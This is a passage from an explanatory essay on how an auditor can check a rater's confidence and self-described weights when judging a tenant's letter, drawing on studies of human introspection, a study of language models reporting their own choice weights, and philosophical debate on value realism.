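Item 5 is partly a prediction. An auditor could get some evidence about whether the letter is provoking by showing it to a group of landlords and asking how they would react. Whether it is firm enough is a value question. For that, the auditor can ask housing advisers who have read the whole correspondence to judge the letter separately from one another and from the rater.

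If the advisers disagree, a confident rater may simply hold a minority view. Much of the difficulty comes from asking only "How confident are you?" without specifying about what. The auditor can instead ask "How likely are you to give the same verdict next month?" and "How many of ten advisers would agree with you?", and later check both answers. A rater might sensibly answer 95% to the first and four to the second.

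### Knowing one's own weights

There is no answer key for the right weights, but an auditor can check whether the weights a rater believes it uses match its choices.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, had people choose from sets of three imaginary homes 14 times. They estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave to six features, such as commuting time and the mortgage. They also asked people what percentage of their decisions each feature had accounted for. The stated and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.54. In a second study, covering homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, the correlation was about 0.5 for each type of choice, while people's average confidence in their stated weights was about 80 out of 100.

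People seem to know their weights better than the correlation suggests, and so may be less overconfident than they look. Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights, so even simulated people who knew their weights perfectly would have scored just 0.59 to 0.65. Stated weights also predicted choices a day or two later almost as well as estimated ones did, at 81.5% against 83.6%.

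People can know their weights and still choose badly. In a third study, people picked one of three songs from descriptions and then listened to all three. Only 40% liked their chosen song best, compared with the roughly one third expected from random picks. The tenant's rater could likewise apply its weights faithfully and still choose the reply that the tenant would find less useful.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports higher correlations with 100 choices and nine features, averaging 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. People described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring the weights from what they had chosen. These correlations aren't comparable with Cash and Oppenheimer's, which measure whether people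 who claim to care more about a feature than others do really give it more weight. Morris and colleagues compared the features within each person, an easy test for someone who uses only one feature. About half of the people in the studies of homes used only one, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

Only 40% of the participants appeared to combine all the features in a weighted sum. The others used shortcuts, such as basing their decision on a single feature. Asking raters who use shortcuts for five exact weights may produce numbers that don't describe how they judge.

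Language models can report, to some extent, how much weight they give to different features when making choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose as 100 invented characters would. Each character had random weights for five features, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked for the weights in separate conversations, the models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their choices. Without this training, the correlations were close to zero, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The experiment didn't test whether the models knew which of their reports were wrong.

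For the tenant's rubric, the auditor can ask a rater to state the weight it gives each item, then have it choose between many pairs of replies whose item results are known. If the rater says it gives the deadline a weight of 0.3 but its choices imply 0.1, it has misdescribed its own judgment, regardless of which weight is better.

### Whether a value judgment can still be mistaken

Some people hold that a verdict on tone can be wrong even if nobody can prove it, a view philosophers call realism about value. This view fits how people talk when they change their minds. A rater that discovers the effect of the names will probably say that its earlier verdicts were wrong, rather than that its taste has changed. For a realist, the missing answer key limits what auditors can find out, just as missing records limit what historians can find out about an event. The rater's confidence in its verdicts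 on item 5 may then track the truth well or badly, but nobody can measure how well.

Others think that only consistency and agreement are left to measure. Cash and Oppenheimer define subjective decisions as depending on a person's preferences, feelings, values, tastes or beliefs rather than on fact. Plate and colleagues explain confidence in a preference as the probability of making the same choice again, rather than the probability of being correct. One argument for this view is that anyone who corrects a verdict on tone can only offer another verdict. A "wrong" verdict would then be one that conflicts with the rater's other judgments or with other people's.

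The prejudiced rater is a problem for this second view. If the rater believes in treating people equally, the view's defenders can say its verdicts conflict with that belief. But if neither the rater nor its colleagues believe this, checking for consistency and agreement will not reveal an error. Realists can say the rater is wrong regardless, which seems right to me in this case, but they have no method for deciding which of two thoughtful advisers is mistaken about an ordinary letter.

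Part of the dispute disappears when a verdict is about what suits a particular person. Plate and colleagues give the example of a car buyer, whose priorities determine whether a sports car or a station wagon is the better choice. Similarly, a rater who calls a threat of court action proportionate may be wrong about this tenant, and the tenant can say so. The tenant's view can serve as a rough answer key for some verdicts on items 4 and 5, but it doesn't help when the tenant's own wishes are unfair to the landlord.

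Both sides could run the same tests but would interpret the results differently. Suppose a rater gives 90% confidence to each of a set of tone verdicts and later repeats 88% of them. Someone who takes the second view can call the rater well calibrated, provided the 90% was a forecast of how often it would repeat its verdicts. A realist would say the rater has predicted its own behaviour well and may still be wrong about the letters.
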